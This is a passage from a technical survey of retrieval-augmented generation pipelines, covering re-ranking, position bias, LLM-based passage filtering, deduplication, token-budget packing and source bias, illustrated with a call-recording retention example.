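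Thirteen attention heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, match question words to passage words. They respond strongly to the same word and more weakly to related words, which gives a "soft" version of BM25's word count. As in BM25, each further repetition adds less, and extra irrelevant text lowers the final score. The model's embedding table, which represents its vocabulary as numbers, also stores something close to inverse document frequency, a measure of how rare a word is. When the researchers edited the table to make a word count as rarer, passages that repeated it generally scored higher. Heads near the end of the model then combine the matches, giving more weight to rare words.

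To test how much of the score this explains, Lu and colleagues fitted a linear formula to the matching and rarity signals inside the model. On 12 collections, the formula's output had a median correlation of 0.84 with the model's scores, compared with 0.46 for ordinary BM25. Squaring 0.84 gives 0.71, so the formula accounts for roughly 70% of the variation. The rest could come from non-linear effects, parts of the network they didn't examine, or knowledge from the model's original training.

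The formula takes its inputs from inside the network, so it can't replace the model. The finding also covers only one small model, and larger re-rankers may rely more on other signals. Still, it suggests that a small cross-encoder is good at matching phrases with similar meanings, such as "retention period" and "how long we keep", which BM25 can't do. Such a match is little evidence that a rule is still in force.

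### Ranking the whole list with a language model

A listwise re-ranker puts many candidates into one prompt and has a language model order them. In the original version, the model writes out a ranking of passage numbers. Long lists don't fit well in one prompt, so the re-ranker often uses a sliding window. With 100 candidates and a window of 20, it starts with the lowest-ranked 20, moves up 10 places and repeats, which takes nine calls. Good passages can move up from one window to the next.

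Unlike a cross-encoder, which scores each candidate separately, a language model can compare candidates directly. This should help when two passages cover the same point and one is more specific. But generated rankings can omit passages or break the required format, and generating text is slow. A faster method, FIRST, ranks all the passages by the scores the model gives their labels as the first token of its answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives typical response times of 10 to 70 milliseconds for specialised decision models and 0.5 to 5 seconds for models that generate text, with wide variation by hardware and input length.

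Bigger models help more on some subjects than on others. Abdallah and colleagues had re-rankers reorder BM25's top 100 results on standard test collections. On web search questions from 2019, a small MiniLM cross-encoder had an nDCG@10 of 0.708, and MonoT5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that also scores passages one at a time, had 0.718. On questions about COVID-19, the scores were 0.691 and 0.807. They also wrote questions about events after the models' training, and found that language models' advantage on familiar questions didn't reliably carry over to these new ones. Scores on old public benchmarks may therefore overstate how well a large re-ranker will do on a company's private documents.

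A more recent comparison, published by Gruber in November 2026, covers 31 systems on 35 test sets. Nine were dedicated re-rankers. The other 22 used "decision models", a class that appeared in September 2026 and returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Gruber used these models either pointwise, asking one yes-or-no question per passage, or by asking a single multiple-choice question with the candidates as options.

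| System | Method | Average nDCG@10 | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | One passage at a time | 0.540 | $1.27 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.3 | Multiple choice | 0.538 | $0.99 |
| Voyage Rerank 3 | Dedicated re-ranker | 0.540 | $2.84 |
| Cohere Rerank 4 Pro | Dedicated re-ranker | 0.540 | $5.05 |

For comparison, Gruber cites a cost of $0.596 per question for an early system in which GPT-4 wrote out the ranking.

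The averages are equal, but the results differ by benchmark. On BRIGHT, where matching a question to a document takes reasoning, 17 of the 22 decision-model set-ups scored higher than the best dedicated re-ranker. On BEIR, a broad set of ordinary retrieval tasks, dedicated re-rankers led by about 0.02. A company whose staff mostly ask direct questions about its rules probably has little to gain from switching to a decision model, except on price.

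Two practical problems don't show up in the averages either. First, Google's content filter blocked 6.8% of questions to one model because of words in the candidates, although the candidates came from harmless public benchmarks. With multiple choice, one blocked passage loses the ranking for the entire question. Second, on German documents averaging about 8,400 tokens, every system that received only the first 1,024 tokens ranked the documents worse than a good first-stage search did. With 8,192 tokens, 23 of the 31 systems clearly beat the embedding search. Re-ranking chunks instead of whole documents mostly avoids this second problem.

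Some pipelines use both kinds of re-ranker. In *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation*, a paper on searching for things people only half remember, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) run a pointwise re-ranker first and then have a 72-billion-parameter language model order the remaining candidates.

### When the input order changes the ranking

A candidate's position in the prompt shouldn't affect its rank. It can't with a pointwise re-ranker, whose input contains only one candidate, but it often does with a listwise one. When Gruber shuffled the candidates for a set of scientific claims, nDCG@10 fell by 0.130 for Perplexity Decider v1.2, by 0.049 for v1.3, and by 0.345 (from 0.525 to 0.180) for Drex Max v1.1. The score for Google's Gemini Decision 1 barely changed.

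In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved the relevant passage through all 20 positions in the prompt and found that existing re-rankers did worse when it came late. They suggest this is because language models tend to give extra attention to early tokens, and because the training lists usually come from a search engine, which puts most of the relevant passages near the top. A model trained on such lists can reduce its loss by favouring early positions.

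Their correction, DebiasFirst, rearranges each training list so that every passage appears in many positions. It also measures how often the model moves a passage from each input position to each output position, and gives common moves less weight in the loss. The table gives average nDCG@10 on ten collections.

| Training | Search order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| No rearrangement | 0.502 | 0.403 |
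| Random shuffling | 0.516 | 0.498 |
| DebiasFirst | 0.524 | 0.520 |

Random shuffling, which earlier models such as RankZephyr already used, removes most of the problem. DebiasFirst removes nearly all the rest, but it does slightly worse than RankZephyr when the relevant passage is already among the first three. Qiao and colleagues tested it only with 20 candidates at a time.

Lv, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Emptiness*, correct the bias without retraining. Their method, CapCal, runs the prompt a second time with every passage left blank. Any preference that remains must come from position, so the method subtracts it:

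$$S(d) = P(d \mid \text{full}) - \alpha \left( P(d \mid \text{blank}) - \frac{1}{n} \right)$$

Here n is the number of candidates still to rank, and α grows when the model is less certain. With five candidates and an α of 0.5, suppose the first passage gets a probability of 0.35 with the text and 0.40 without it. Its corrected score is 0.35 − 0.5 × (0.40 − 1/5), or 0.25. If the fourth passage gets 0.30 with the text and 0.15 without it, its corrected score is 0.30 − 0.5 × (0.15 − 1/5), or 0.325, so it ranks above the first.

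The correction helped small models most. On five collections outside web search, it raised the average nDCG@10 of a 0.6-billion-parameter model from 0.297 to 0.356, and that of a 7-billion-parameter model from 0.395 to 0.416. The larger model got slightly worse on two of the five web search sets. CapCal adds one pass, compared with ten for a method that averages rankings of shuffled lists. But it needs the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

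A correction for position bias can also appear to work without making rankings stable. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) had three language models rank the same 25 films or books, presented in 20 different orders. With one model and no correction, two rankings of the same films agreed on about 82% of pairs. A method called STELLA gave items in every input position a nearly equal chance of reaching the top five and put a relevant film there more often, but its rankings agreed on only 56% of pairs, barely better than chance. Repeatedly choosing the best item, removing it and reshuffling the rest raised agreement to 91% but required 25 sequential passes. In the uncorrected rankings, items in early positions were at a disadvantage, the opposite of what Qiao and colleagues found, so a team can't assume the direction of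 its own model's bias.

A re-ranker is most useful when the first stage has put a relevant passage far down the list, but a model that favours early positions is least reliable in those cases. If dense search puts the scanned memo in 80th place, a listwise re-ranker may rank it low partly because it was 80th. Gruber argues that order effects do no harm in a search pipeline because the first stage has already put the candidates in a sensible order, which is reasonable for the average question but not for cases like this one.

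### How many candidates to score

Scoring as many candidates as the budget allows can make results worse, even though it gives the re-ranker more chances to find a relevant passage. In *Drowning in Documents* (November 2024), Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues tested re-rankers on far larger candidate sets than usual, up to the full collection. They found that gains shrank as the sets grew, and that quality fell beyond a certain point. The re-rankers frequently gave high scores to documents with no apparent connection to the question.

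Even a small error rate can cause this. Suppose a re-ranker scores one irrelevant passage in 1,000 above the relevant one. The expected number of such passages is 0.1 among 100 candidates but 100 among 100,000, which is enough to push the relevant passage far out of the top ten. Hard negatives may add to the problem, because a model trained on passages from BM25's top 100 has had little exposure to passages that no search would have returned.

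In a July 2025 revision, Jacob and colleagues described a gradual decline after initial gains, which can end in worse quality. Later studies mostly tested up to 100 candidates, and there the effect is small:

- In a system that traces scientific claims on social media to their sources, Bhuyan and Deka (2026), in *KhyontekAl at CheckThat! 2026*, tried five depths between 20 and 100. Their measure, which rewards placing the right paper near the top of the first five, stayed between 0.593 and 0.595.
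- Yang and Zhao re-ranked page images with two versions of their method. Going from 5 candidates to 20 raised nDCG@5 from 0.652 to 0.711 with one version, and going on to 100 lowered it to 0.705. The other version kept improving slightly, from 0.690 at 20 to 0.702 at 100.
- *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) reports that answers could get worse beyond 30 documents on one test set and 40 on another. This re-ranker takes in all the documents together, and the paper suggests that the long input degrades its ranking.

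Re-ranking 50 to 100 candidates with a pointwise cross-encoder therefore carries little risk, and the extra candidates mainly add processing time. A listwise model can reach its limit with fewer candidates. None of these results supports sending thousands of passages to a re-ranker to compensate for a weak first stage.

### Mixing in the retriever's score

Most pipelines discard the first-stage score once the cross-encoder has run. Yang and Zhao tested whether it still contains useful information. For each question, they rescaled both sets of scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then combined them:

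$$f = (1-w)\,z(b) + w\,z(s)$$

Here b is the retriever's score, s is the re-ranker's, z is the rescaling and w is the weight on the re-ranker. The best weight depends on three correlations: c_b between the retriever's score and relevance, c_s between the re-ranker's score and relevance, and ρ between the two scores:

$$w^* = \frac{c_s - \rho\, c_b}{(c_b + c_s)(1-\rho)}$$

If c_b is 0.4, c_s is 0.6 and ρ is 0.5, the best weight for the re-ranker's score is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. The retriever's score should get some weight whenever c_b is greater than ρ times c_s, because it then carries information about relevance that the re-ranker's score lacks. If c_b fell to 0.3 in this example, the best weight for the re-ranker's score would be 1 and the retriever would add nothing.

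The researchers then tried every weight in steps of 0.05 with a full-size cross-encoder, on 12 collections and with two retrievers. The cross-encoder alone was not the best choice in any of the 24 cases. The median best weight was 0.80, and the cross-encoder alone scored an average of 1.5 points lower than the best weight on nDCG@5 (on a scale of 100), and up to 4.3 points lower. The researchers used the correct answers to find the best weights, so a live system would gain somewhat less. The documents were also page images, with 20 candidates per question.

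Bhuyan and Deka found the opposite with text. They also tried weighted mixes, but the cross-encoder did best alone, after further training on examples from their own task. That training raised their measure from 0.595 to 0.622, compared with 0.584 for dense search alone. Based on the formula, one possible explanation is that a re-ranker that fits the task well already captures most of the retriever's information. An off-the-shelf re-ranker is more likely to benefit from mixing. Testing this takes little extra computation because the retriever's and re-ranker's scores already exist.

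### Why a raw score is not a probability

Lu and colleagues studied a MiniLM model whose raw scores averaged 5.1 on one set of passages and −2.0 on another. A sigmoid converts these averages to 0.99 and 0.12. Such values can be read as probabilities of relevance only if, for example, 80% of passages scoring 0.8 are relevant, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

One reason is the mix of training examples. With one relevant passage for every seven irrelevant ones, the odds of relevance before looking at the text are 1 to 7. Suppose a model's outputs are accurate for that mix, and it gives a passage 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. The text has then raised the odds by a factor of 28. In a live candidate set with 2 relevant passages out of 100, the starting odds are 2 to 98, and the same factor raises them to 0.57 to 1, a probability of 36%.

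A second problem is that listwise training lets the general level of the scores vary from question to question. A third is that multiple-choice probabilities must add up to 1 over the whole list, so the memo and the chat thread can't both score above 0.5, even though both are necessary for a correct answer about call recordings. Gruber also notes that some models give many candidates the same score close to zero.

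This matters when a pipeline keeps every passage above a fixed cut-off, but not when it only sorts the candidates for one question, because then only their order counts. A threshold of 0.5 might keep 40 passages for a question in everyday words and none for a question full of rare product codes, even if both have two relevant passages. Keeping a fixed number, such as the top ten, avoids this problem but fills the list even when nothing in the collection answers the question. A team that needs a cut-off can set it using a few hundred labelled questions from its own collection, and should recheck it after changing the re-ranker, the chunk size or the first-stage search.

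### The three documents re-ordered

If the scanned memo stays in about 140th place, the cross-encoder never receives it. Suppose instead that the team enlarges the candidate set to 150, or parses the memo again. These invented scores show what a typical cross-encoder might do:

| Passage | Raw score | After the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Handbook page (24 months) | 6.2 | 0.998 |
| Memo, parsed again (12 months) | 5.7 | 0.997 |
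| Memo, with scanning errors | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Chat thread (open complaints) | −0.8 | 0.31 |

The handbook page ranks first because it repeats the question's words and states a period. With clean text, the memo scores almost as high, since "12 months" answers "how long" just as well as "24 months" does. A small change in wording could reverse their order. With the scanning errors, the memo's readable words still raise its score somewhat, but passages about how to make or share call recordings could easily score higher and push it out of the top ten.

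The chat thread scores lowest. It contains "recordings" but not "call", and it gives a condition instead of a number of months. A cut-off of 0.5 would remove the thread, along with the exception for open complaints. Mixing in the first-stage score would widen the handbook page's lead, because that page also ranked first in the original search.

Many re-rankers respond weakly to instructions such as "use only official memos" when these are added to the question. *Every Clause Counts* (2026) tested conditions on a document's audience, format, length, source, language and keywords. On a measure of how well the ranking followed the condition, RankZephyr averaged 14.5 and GPT-4o 33.5. The paper's own method, which checks each candidate with separate questions about what kind of document it is, reached 50.9. None of the six conditions concerned whether a document was still in force. A team could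 handle that outside the re-ranker by using stored dates to remove old pages or rank them lower, provided the index recorded the dates correctly.

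## Filtering and packing passages with a language model

Filtering and packing determine how many of the re-ranked passages the generator receives, and how much of each. A filter can drop whole passages or cut sentences from the ones it keeps. A packing step then removes near-copies and fits the rest into a token budget, a limit on the length of the context. Many pipelines do only some of these steps, and the order of the steps varies.

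### Relevance and usefulness

Re-rankers mostly score relevance, meaning whether a passage is on the topic of the question. A filter should ideally select for usefulness, meaning whether the passage improves the answer. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define the usefulness of a passage d for a question q as the change in accuracy when a generator L receives it:

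$$u(d) = \text{Acc}(L(q,d)) - \text{Acc}(L(q,\varnothing))$$

The second term is the generator's accuracy without any passage. In the call-recordings example, the handbook page is highly relevant, but its usefulness is at best zero because it leads the generator to the wrong period.

Zhang and colleagues tested four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On two of three sets of factual questions, only about half of the passages that people had marked as the right evidence were useful to a given model. Sometimes the model could already answer correctly without the passage, and sometimes it failed to use the passage. They acknowledge that even when the model doesn't need a passage, a reader can use it to check the answer.

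### Asking a language model which passages to keep

The simplest filter is a judging prompt. Its input is the question, the numbered passages (ideally with their dates and sources) and an instruction such as:

> For each passage, reply "keep" if it would help someone write a correct and complete answer to the question, and "drop" if it would not. Give a short reason.

The output is one decision per passage, which a program then applies. For the call-recordings question, it might be:

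| Passage | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Handbook page, 2023 | Keep | Gives a retention period |
| 2. Memo, September 2026 | Keep | Gives a retention period |
| 3. Guide to sharing recordings | Drop | About sharing, not retention |
| 4. Chat thread | Drop | About complaints; gives no period |

Every reason is accurate, but the filter has kept the obsolete page and dropped the exception.

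The prompt used by Zhang and colleagues counts a passage as useful only if it contributes to a correct and complete answer and its information is new to the model. All four models identified useful passages better when judging 20 passages in one prompt than when judging them one at a time. For the largest model, judging them together raised the F1 score, which penalizes both wrongly kept and wrongly dropped passages, from 44 to 51 out of 100. But it also made models more likely to keep passages when none were useful.

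Giving the judge a draft answer generally helped too. But in the call-recordings example, a draft based on the same passages might say "24 months", and the judge might then drop the memo because it contradicts the draft.

These filters improved the final answers only slightly. On questions that people had typed into Google, Llama 3.1 8B was right 58.1% of the time with all 20 passages, 59.0% with the passages it selected itself, and 59.9% with those the larger Qwen3-32B selected. With only the passages that were useful to it by the formula above, it reached 76.2%. A live system couldn't make that last selection, which requires knowing the right answer, but the result shows how much room for improvement remains.

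Another approach scores passages on more than relevance. In *Relevance Isn't All You Need*, LeVine and Varjavand (2025) had GPT-4o score each passage from 0 to 10 for relevance and from 0 to 5 for each of depth, diversity of perspectives, clarity, authority and recency. The total is the relevance score plus half the sum of the other five. On 107 questions about AI papers, re-ranking by relevance alone brought in more relevant passages but made the answers worse than no re-ranking, while the combined score improved both. This was one small test, and another language model graded the answers. Recency adds at most 2.5 of the 22.5 possible points, so a new memo full of scanning errors could still score below a clean old page.

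### Measuring the generator's confidence

*InfoGain-RAG* (2025) replaces the judge's opinion with a measurement. Its "document information gain" is the amount by which a passage d raises the generator's confidence in the right answer y to a question x:

$$\text{DIG}(d \mid x) = p(y \mid x, d) - p(y \mid x)$$

The confidence p comes from the probabilities that the generator assigns to the tokens of the right answer. Simply multiplying them would penalise long answers, so the method first averages each token's probability with those of its neighbours. It also gives the first three tokens slightly more weight.

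Suppose the recorded right answer is "12 months" and the generator's confidence in it is 0.10 without any passage. These invented figures show the gain from each document:

| Passage | Confidence in "12 months" | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Memo | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Chat thread | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Handbook page | 0.04 | −0.06 |

A live system doesn't have the right answer, so the researchers used the measure to create training data. They computed the gain for passages retrieved for 110,000 trivia questions, then trained a small re-ranker to separate passages with a gain above 0.5 from those below −0.2. For a new question, this re-ranker scores 100 candidates and takes the top four. It then drops any that score below 0.2, but always keeps at least two.

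The table shows the percentage of trivia questions answered correctly. The middle column uses the new ranking without a cut-off.

| Generator | Original search order | New ranking | New ranking and cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.9 | 68.2 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.9 | 73.6 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1 | 67.8 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.7 | 71.2 | 74.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the ranking, while the cut-off added between 1.1 and 3.6 points across the six generators in this test. The method also worked on Google questions, which were not in its training data. Qwen2.5-72B's score on them rose from 40.3% to 58.1%, compared with 53.9% when it used a commercial re-ranker about 20 times larger. With GPT-4.1, the two re-rankers performed almost equally well.

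Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More for RAG*, use a similar measure that doesn't require the right answer. The generator writes a trial answer, and for each token the method computes the entropy of the K most likely options, which is high when the probability is spread evenly. Dividing by log K puts the result between 0 and 1, and the average over the answer is the uncertainty, U. The gain from a passage is the drop in uncertainty:

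$$\text{IG}(d,q) = U(q) - U(q \mid d)$$

The uncertainty is 1 when two options have probabilities of 50% each, and 0.29 when they have 95% and 5%. The method needs a trial answer for every candidate passage and drops passages whose gain is below a threshold. In a test where the generator received several passages, the method raised the F1 score of the answers by 12–20% and cut the input by 76–79%, compared with using the first-stage results directly.

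However, the generator can be certain and still be wrong. The handbook page gives a single clear figure, so it would probably make the generator very sure of "24 months". *InfoGain-RAG* acknowledges a related weakness in its measure, which can't identify factual errors in a document.

### A cheap filter before the language model reads

Checking hundreds of documents with a language model takes a lot of compute, so some pipelines first use a cross-encoder to discard most of the irrelevant ones. Sveistrys and Kunert (2025), in *PluriHopRAG*, built such a filter for what they call pluri-hop questions, such as "What are the highest and lowest haemoglobin values in all of this patient's blood tests?" Leaving out one report can make the answer wrong, and nothing in the other reports shows that one is missing.

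The filter works as follows:

1. A language model writes an imaginary summary of a relevant document, along with questions to ask of each real one.
2. For each document, a search finds the chunks that best match those questions.
3. A cross-encoder scores the combined chunks against the imaginary summary.
4. The program discards the document if the score is below 0.1.

In a test with 48 questions about 191 wind-industry reports, the filter removed almost 50% of the irrelevant documents and 10% of the relevant ones. Sveistrys and Kunert consider the loss of relevant documents small compared with the savings in language-model calls.

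Whether losing 10% of the relevant documents is a small loss depends on the question. Suppose 5 of 20 documents are relevant. After filtering, an average of 4.5 relevant documents and slightly more than 7.5 irrelevant ones remain, so precision (the share of documents that are relevant) rises from 25% to about 37%. But if losses are independent, the chance that all five relevant documents survive is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With ten relevant documents, the chance that all survive is 35%.

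Losses may well not be independent. If several relevant reports share an unusual layout, the filter might lose them together. Complete sets would then be more common, but each failure would tend to remove more of the evidence. The filter is worth using when any one of the five documents can answer the question. If the answer needs all five, a 41% chance of losing evidence is hard to justify, and a lower threshold would be safer.

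### Cutting sentences and compressing passages

Even a useful passage usually contains sentences that the generator doesn't need. Mohamed, Elhoseiny and colleagues (2026), in *XProvence*, have the re-ranker remove them, which avoids a separate pass through another model:

1. The re-ranker takes in the question and the passage together, as usual.
2. Besides the relevance score, it outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each token in the passage.
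3. The program marks each token as relevant if its number is above a threshold.
4. It keeps a sentence if more than half of the tokens are relevant.

The training labels came from a language model that answered questions from a passage and cited the sentences it had used. On two multilingual sets of questions about Wikipedia, the method cut 40–60% of the context without making answers worse. But the correct answers were short, so losing a qualifier probably wouldn't have lowered the score.

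Processing the whole passage at once helps with sentences that depend on each other. If one sentence mentions recordings and the next begins "We keep them", a model that scores the second sentence alone can't identify what "them" refers to. *EnComp* (Do, Tran and colleagues, 2026) also processes the full context together, using a model trained to estimate how much each sentence contributes. It was about as accurate as the best alternative, used 3.7 times less memory and ran nearly three times as fast.

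Compression goes further than pruning by rewriting the text. Tang and colleagues cite RECOMP, a method that turns the retrieved passages into summaries. In such a step, the model receives the question and the passages with their source labels, and might output "The company keeps call recordings for 12 months (memo, September 2026)". A summary can be much shorter than a pruned passage, but the model may merge two sources into one statement or reduce the exception to "sometimes longer". Pruning leaves the surviving sentences in their original words.

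*MARVEL* (2026) describes a research assistant in which a smaller language model checks each passage and keeps only the relevant portions. The system then removes duplicates and stores the remaining text with its source tags.

### Removing near-duplicates

Near-duplicates come from overlapping chunks, copied pages and repeated boilerplate. A common way to find them is to compare short runs of words:

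1. List every run of five consecutive words in each passage.
2. For each pair of passages, divide the number of runs they share by the number of different runs in the two combined. (A technique called MinHash estimates this quickly.)
3. If the result is above a threshold, such as 0.8, keep only the higher-ranked passage.

Removing near-duplicates can delete a correction. Suppose someone updates a 200-word policy page by changing "24" to "12". Each version has 196 five-word runs, and only five of them contain the changed number. The two versions share 191 of 201 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.95, so the program deletes whichever version ranks lower, even if it is the new one. A safer rule is to compare numbers and dates before deleting anything.

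Berdyugina, Cohen and Rioual (2026), in *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Through Chunk Filtering*, tested several methods of removing duplicates from the index itself. MinHash removed few chunks. Treating chunks as duplicates when they mentioned exactly the same names, places and other entities made the index 25–36% smaller, and recall usually fell by less than 6%. But some of the deleted chunks contained information needed for the test questions, and the researchers didn't test the effect on generated answers.

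Removing exact copies seems to do little harm to accuracy. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, gave four generators up to five documents about fictional events, so the models couldn't answer from memory. Llama 3.1 8B was right 72.6% of the time with one document, 72.1% with five copies of it and 71.6% with five paraphrases. With five documents from different genres, such as a news story and a blog post, it was right 87.8% of the time. A duplicate filter that compares meanings might remove some of these varied documents because they report the same fact.

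Much of the improvement could come from having one document that is easy for the model to use, rather than from diversity. Given only an encyclopaedia entry, the same model was right 84.6% of the time, compared with 61.9% given only a social media post, on a somewhat larger set of questions. A set of five genres always includes an encyclopaedia entry. Keeping several versions still makes sense when there is room, since a pipeline's designer can't know in advance which document will be easy for the model to use.

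### Fitting passages into a token budget

The usual packing method is greedy. The program goes down the ranked list, adds each passage that fits in the remaining budget and skips any that doesn't. Suppose the budget is 500 tokens and the list is:

| Passage | Score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Handbook page | 0.95 | 260 |
| Copy of that page in a staff guide | 0.93 | 200 |
| Memo | 0.90 | 180 |
| Chat thread | 0.40 | 60 |

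The program packs the handbook page and its copy, which take up 460 tokens, and has no room for either of the other two passages. If it removes the copy first, the remaining three passages fit exactly. The program should therefore remove duplicates before packing. Some pipelines also limit the number of passages from one source.

*CURATOR* (Dasgupta, Parikh and Gangadharaiah, 2026) packs sentences and table cells instead of whole passages. On questions that combine facts from several documents, a 120-billion-parameter generator with a budget of 128 tokens answered 19.3% correctly from whole passages and 48.7% from the sentences *CURATOR* selected. With 2,048 tokens, all four selection methods scored between 56.5% and 56.8%. On financial reports, whole passages still scored much lower at 2,048 tokens (37.5%, compared with at least 53.5% for smaller units), probably because large tables filled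 much of the budget. Careful selection therefore matters most when the token budget is small or the documents are bulky.

### Choosing passages as a set

Some passages matter only in combination. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of a question asking which river flows through the host city of the 2012 Olympics. One sentence says that London hosted the Games, and another says that the Thames flows through London. The second doesn't mention the Olympics, so a language model that judges the sentences separately could reasonably drop it.

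One solution is to judge every sentence with all the others in view, but in the researchers' test this took 20 seconds and 293,000 input tokens per question. Judging all the sentences in a single pass took 0.9 seconds and 11,400 tokens, but with a budget of 512 tokens it found 28% of the evidence, compared with 32% for the slower method. The researchers then trained the single-pass model on sets of different sizes, which raised its share to 37% at about the same speed.

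A model can find most of the evidence overall and still miss part of it for some questions. On legal contracts, the trained model found 87% of the evidence with 512 tokens, but found all of it for only 80% of questions. On a set of claims to fact-check, the figures were 85% and 70%.

A language model can also choose the set directly. The prompt in *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) contains the question, the numbered passages and a checklist of what the evidence should provide. The model must return the numbers of the smallest set that meets the whole checklist, and each passage must cover something that the others don't. For the call-recordings question, the model would probably keep the chat thread if the checklist included "any exceptions to the rule". Without that item, the instruction to choose the smallest set would favor leaving the thread out.

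Checklists can also miss connections between passages. *RCER* (2026) describes a selector that first writes an analysis of how the passages relate, then chooses among them. This raised answer F1 scores by 3.4 points on two-step questions and 8.6 points on four-step questions, compared with choosing directly. The selector also kept all the necessary evidence more often than a method that matched passages to separate requirements.

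Researchers can build training examples for such selectors by removing passages one at a time. *Context-Picker* (2025) uses this "leave-one-out" method to find the smallest set from which a generator can still answer correctly. *OptiSet* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses changes in the whole set's usefulness to distinguish complementary passages from redundant ones. Both approaches depend on how the researchers define a correct answer. If the reference answer is just "12 months", removing the chat thread doesn't change whether the generator's answer counts as correct, so the selector learns to treat such passages as unnecessary.

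### Exceptions and dissenting passages

Filters that reward confidence will tend to remove exceptions more directly. Song and colleagues list "conditional constraints" and "contradictory details" among the things that make a generator's answers less stable, and an exception is a conditional constraint.

Filtering may remove dissenting passages for a similar reason. *InfoGain-RAG* treats passages that lower confidence in the recorded answer as misleading or contradictory, and trains its filter to remove them. This works when the recorded answer is correct and complete. But if a company compiled its training answers in 2024, the recorded answer would be "24 months", and the filter would learn to reject documents like the memo. On a disputed question, evidence for a minority view would also lower confidence in the majority answer.

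Neither paper measures how often this happens. Most of the test questions have one short answer, so a filter could delete every exception and still score well. A team that cares about exceptions would need test questions whose answers include them. It could also change the judging prompt so that the filter keeps any passage that "limits, updates or contradicts another passage". Storing the rejected passages with the reasons for rejection would let someone check a sample.

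### Do strong generators need a filter?

Filtering clearly helps when the context contains distractors. Zhang and colleagues gave models the passages that people had marked as the right evidence, then added the top 20 search results. On the Google questions, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 61.2% with Llama 3.1 8B and, less sharply, from 73.6% to 67.4% with the larger Qwen3-32B. In the *InfoGain-RAG* tests, the cut-off helped a 405-billion-parameter generator (3.4 points) about as much as a 7-billion-parameter one (3.6 points).

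*Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* (2026) argues that small models can hardly filter out irrelevant documents, because recognising them may require many network layers. But the results from *InfoGain-RAG*, whose re-ranker has only 335 million parameters, suggest that an imperfect small filter can still help.

All of these generators date from 2025 or earlier. If newer ones are better at ignoring distractors, filtering helps them less, but deleting an exception does just as much harm. Ten passages of 250 tokens total 2,500 tokens, well within the limits of current models. For the call-recordings question, sending all ten might be safer than filtering them, provided the re-ranker has put the chat thread in the top ten.

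## Why some sources are favoured over others

Even when the context contains every passage the answer needs, the generator can produce a misleading answer if some sources take up too much of the context or the generator gives them too much weight. A source here can be a single publication (such as the staff handbook), a type of publisher (such as a government agency), or a kind of text (such as tables or machine-written summaries).

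### Measuring over-prioritisation

Source over-prioritisation means giving a source more of the context or the answer than its evidence warrants. A team can test for it by comparing the source's share of the index, the useful evidence and the context over a few hundred questions. Useful evidence means the passages that people have marked as necessary for a correct answer. The figures in this table are invented.

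| Source | Share of index | Share of useful evidence | Share of context | Context ÷ evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | 20% | 50% | 55% | 1.1 |
| Memos | 10% | 30% | 35% | 1.2 |
| Chat threads | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.5 |

The handbook supplies half of the useful evidence, which justifies nearly all of the space it gets, even though that space is almost three times its share of the index. The main problem is that the chat threads get half the space their evidence warrants.

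Comparing a source's share of the index with its share of the context helps to explain why it is favoured. A source that makes up 70% of both may dominate the context only because of its volume. If it makes up 20% of the index but 70% of the context, either its passages are unusually useful or something in the ranking favours it.

A generator is often right to favour a reliable source, because a claim's source is evidence of whether the claim is true. Suppose past checks show that memos are right 90% of the time and chat messages 60%. If a memo and a message disagree about a question with two possible answers, and their errors are independent, the odds in favour of the memo are 0.9 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 to 1, so the memo has an 86% chance of being right.

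The preference distorts the evidence when it is stronger than the source's record supports, when it depends on something unrelated to accuracy (such as a neat layout), or when it removes a passage that contradicts nothing. The chat thread about open complaints doesn't dispute the memo's 12 months, so the memo's better record is no reason to drop the thread.

A second kind of test keeps the facts fixed and changes only one feature, such as style, format or the publisher's name. If the ranking or the answer changes, that feature has an effect of its own. Most of the experiments below use this design.

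### How relevance training rewards fluent text

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, described earlier, showed that retrievers favour short passages and passages with the answer near the start. Many retrievers also favour text written by language models. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* tested 13 retrievers for this preference on 14 datasets that pair human-written passages with machine-written versions of the same content.

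The measure is the difference between the two kinds of text in their share of the top five results, with higher places counting for more:

$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{human}} w_i - \sum_{i \in \text{machine}} w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Δ runs from −1, when all five results are machine-written, to +1, when all five are human-written. If machine-written passages take first, second and fourth place, their weights add up to 2.06 and those of the human-written passages to 0.89, which gives a Δ of −0.40. The human and machine versions carry nearly the same information, so a neutral retriever's Δ should average about zero.

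Five of the retrievers were trained mainly on large sets of questions paired with passages marked as relevant. All five favoured machine-written text on all 14 datasets, with an average Δ of about −0.10, although some of the individual differences were not statistically significant. The other eight, which were general-purpose embedding models or were trained without relevance labels, showed no consistent preference, though one strongly favoured human text, with a Δ of up to +0.64.

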